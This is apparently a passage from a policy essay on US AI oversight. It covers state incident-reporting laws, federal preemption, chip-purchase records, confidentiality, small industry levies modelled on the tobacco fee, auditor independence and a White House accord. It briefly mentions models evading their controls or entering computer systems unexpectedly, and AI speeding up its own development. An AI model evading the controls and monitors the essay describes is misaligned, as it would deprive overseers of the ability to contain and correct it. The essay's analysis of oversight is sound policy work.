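The Frontier Act, the House bill on audits, would close part of the first gap. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would count loss of control or unauthorized access to a model's weights as an incident even if no one was hurt. Its stricter duties would depend partly on how much a company spends on AI development. A company that had spent $1 billion in three years would be covered once its revenue passed $50 million, so one with no sales would still escape those duties.

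### Whether federal law will override the states

No federal statute overrides the state reporting laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's main attempts to override them: the executive order that created a task force to sue states, a legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

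As introduced in July, the Frontier Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The outline also adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

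Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that large could meet New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere.

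### Records that serve both goals

Records of large chip purchases would help both safety regulators and economists. US export licences already produce some of these records. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, though none had shipped by then. If Tencent's chips were as fast as those in the earlier 10,000-chip example, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two days. At $40,000 each, they would cost $6 billion, and a tax office could use that information too.

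The United States briefly had a similar duty at home. A 2023 executive order required developers to tell the Commerce Department about computing systems capable of training powerful models. The department also proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained such models, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024). The order addressed job disruption too, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

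Figures on what people use models for may be more valuable still. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that, according to figures Anthropic released in September, Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. These figures are a safety warning that AI could soon speed up its own development, and they give labour economists an early measure of how much of a highly paid job AI can do.

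They cannot tell from it how many researchers will lose their jobs. The two call centres in the earlier example used identical assistants, but only one needed fewer people. The AI provider's records would look much the same for both, and only the employers' payrolls would show the difference.

A survey of employers could not reveal that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, because dangerous capabilities appear at a few developers, often before release. Effects on jobs are spread across millions of workplaces and sometimes appear years later. An independent auditor inside a developer could verify both the developer's safety tests and its figures on which tasks its models are used for, but a labour agency would still have to collect the data on jobs.

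### Secrets and private data

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model evaded its controls could help an attacker, and a description of a training method could help a rival catch up. SB 53 lets companies remove such details from published documents if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2028, New York's new office will publish anonymized totals, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess which company had an incident.

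Outside reviewers can reduce the harm from this secrecy without ending it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 and compared the company's public risk report with a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Redactions limited how much detail METR could publish, so the public learned of METR's conclusion but not how large the understatement was. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

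Data on which tasks people use AI for come from customers' conversations, which may contain medical records or business plans. A developer could protect this information by publishing only totals, and only for tasks that many customers share. If just one company in an industry used AI to draft insurance contracts, even a total would reveal what that company was doing.

Statistical agencies usually promise employers confidentiality to get honest answers. The Warner–Hawley bill on job reports provides confidentiality rules for private companies but would publish the data underlying its reports, which could expose listed companies' answers. Honest answers would be even harder to get if the same numbers determined a company's tax bill, as they might under a tax on replacing workers.

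### How small a levy could be

Reports are of little use unless someone can check them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models, has had very little money for this. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Its larger British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, put its budget at about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year in 2025. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

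If an experienced tester costs $500,000 a year including computing time, $10 million pays for 20 testers and $100 million for 200. Governments have to recruit them from a market that AI companies dominate. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

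An industry levy could cover these budgets at a very low rate. The rates in the table are based on frontier developers together selling $100 billion of AI services a year. If they sold half as much, the rates would double.

| What the levy would fund | Yearly cost | Levy on AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI at its 2024 level | $10 million | 0.01% |
| A body the size of Britain's | $88 million | 0.09% |
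| CAISI under the House draft | $100 million | 0.10% |
| Tests of ten developers at $20 million each | $200 million | 0.20% |
| A regulator the size of the US tobacco regulator | $712 million | 0.71% |

A 0.1% levy would add at most 10 cents to a customer's $100 bill. Casar's 3% tax would raise $3 billion from the same sales, enough to fund 30 agencies with budgets of $100 million each. The 0.1% levy would neither slow AI nor redistribute much, so the government could set the rate based only on the cost of oversight.

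New York has already adopted an industry fee. Large developers will pay proportional shares of the new office's costs under the RAISE Act, and California's law has no such provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Earmarking and the tobacco fee

An earmarked tax funds a purpose that the law names in advance. An article in IPS Journal cites the American fuel tax, which funds highways, and the British television fee, which funds the BBC. It suggests AI safety research as one use for a similar tax on AI. But an earmarked tax may not raise enough money. The US federal petrol tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and since 2008 Congress has repeatedly had to top up the highway fund from general revenue.

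American tobacco regulation is a closer model for AI. Under a 2009 law, manufacturers and importers pay for the tobacco work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can spend the fees only on that work. The law fixes the total at $712 million a year from 2019. The FDA divides this among types of product, such as cigarettes and cigars, and then among companies by market share. If cigarette makers owe $600 million and one company has 40% of the market, it pays $240 million. Its payment would not change if smoking fell by a tenth and the shares stayed the same.

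An AI fee should divide the regulator's budget among the companies, as New York's does, so that the regulator loses no funding when the industry shrinks. An agency funded by a fixed percentage of AI sales would lose money in that case, as does a government that relies on AI taxes or owns AI shares.

The tobacco fee also has faults that an AI law could avoid. It does not rise with inflation, and American prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so the $712 million now buys less than $560 million did then. The 2009 law also left e-cigarettes out of the products subject to the fee. As of 2025 their makers still paid nothing, although reviewing e-cigarettes had become a large part of the FDA's work. An AI fee limited to models above 10²⁶ operations could likewise exclude the next important kind of system.

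A guaranteed fee also does not protect an agency from its own government. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many of the FDA's tobacco staff, even though the industry was paying for them.

### Who chooses the inspector

Faivre and Cen warn that taxing AI risks political capture, in which an industry gains influence over the rules that govern it. A fee makes capture more likely if companies can bargain over it. Every five years, American drug companies help negotiate the fees for FDA drug reviews and the targets for how fast the agency works. The tobacco fee has no expiry date and comes with no commitments to companies in return, so tobacco companies have less leverage.

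CAISI is vulnerable for a different reason. Hatheway points out that it tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its findings could stop cooperating. More money would not solve that unless a law also gave CAISI the right to access models.

Private auditors face the most direct pressure, because a company can replace an auditor who finds too many problems. Under the Frontier Act, the largest developers would each hire a verification organization licensed by the government, and Congress's auditors would report annually on whether these organizations were independent of the industry. METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations and accepting no payment from developers, though it accepts free use of their models.

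There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects how honestly they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Some factories were instead given randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. Repeat checks would be harder for AI, because a model's hidden abilities are much harder to measure than pollution, but a small levy could pay for assigned auditors in the same way.

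### The White House deadlines

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

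None of these commitments covers jobs, prices or the distribution of AI's profits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of oversight (internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee), all concerned with safety. External auditors could easily also check figures on how much AI is used for each task, but nobody has asked them to.

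The accord is voluntary, and the auditors will report to the boards of the companies they audit. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has suggested that officials could check compliance too, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For now, the companies are both writing the standards and hiring the auditors, who could start work a month before the standards are due.
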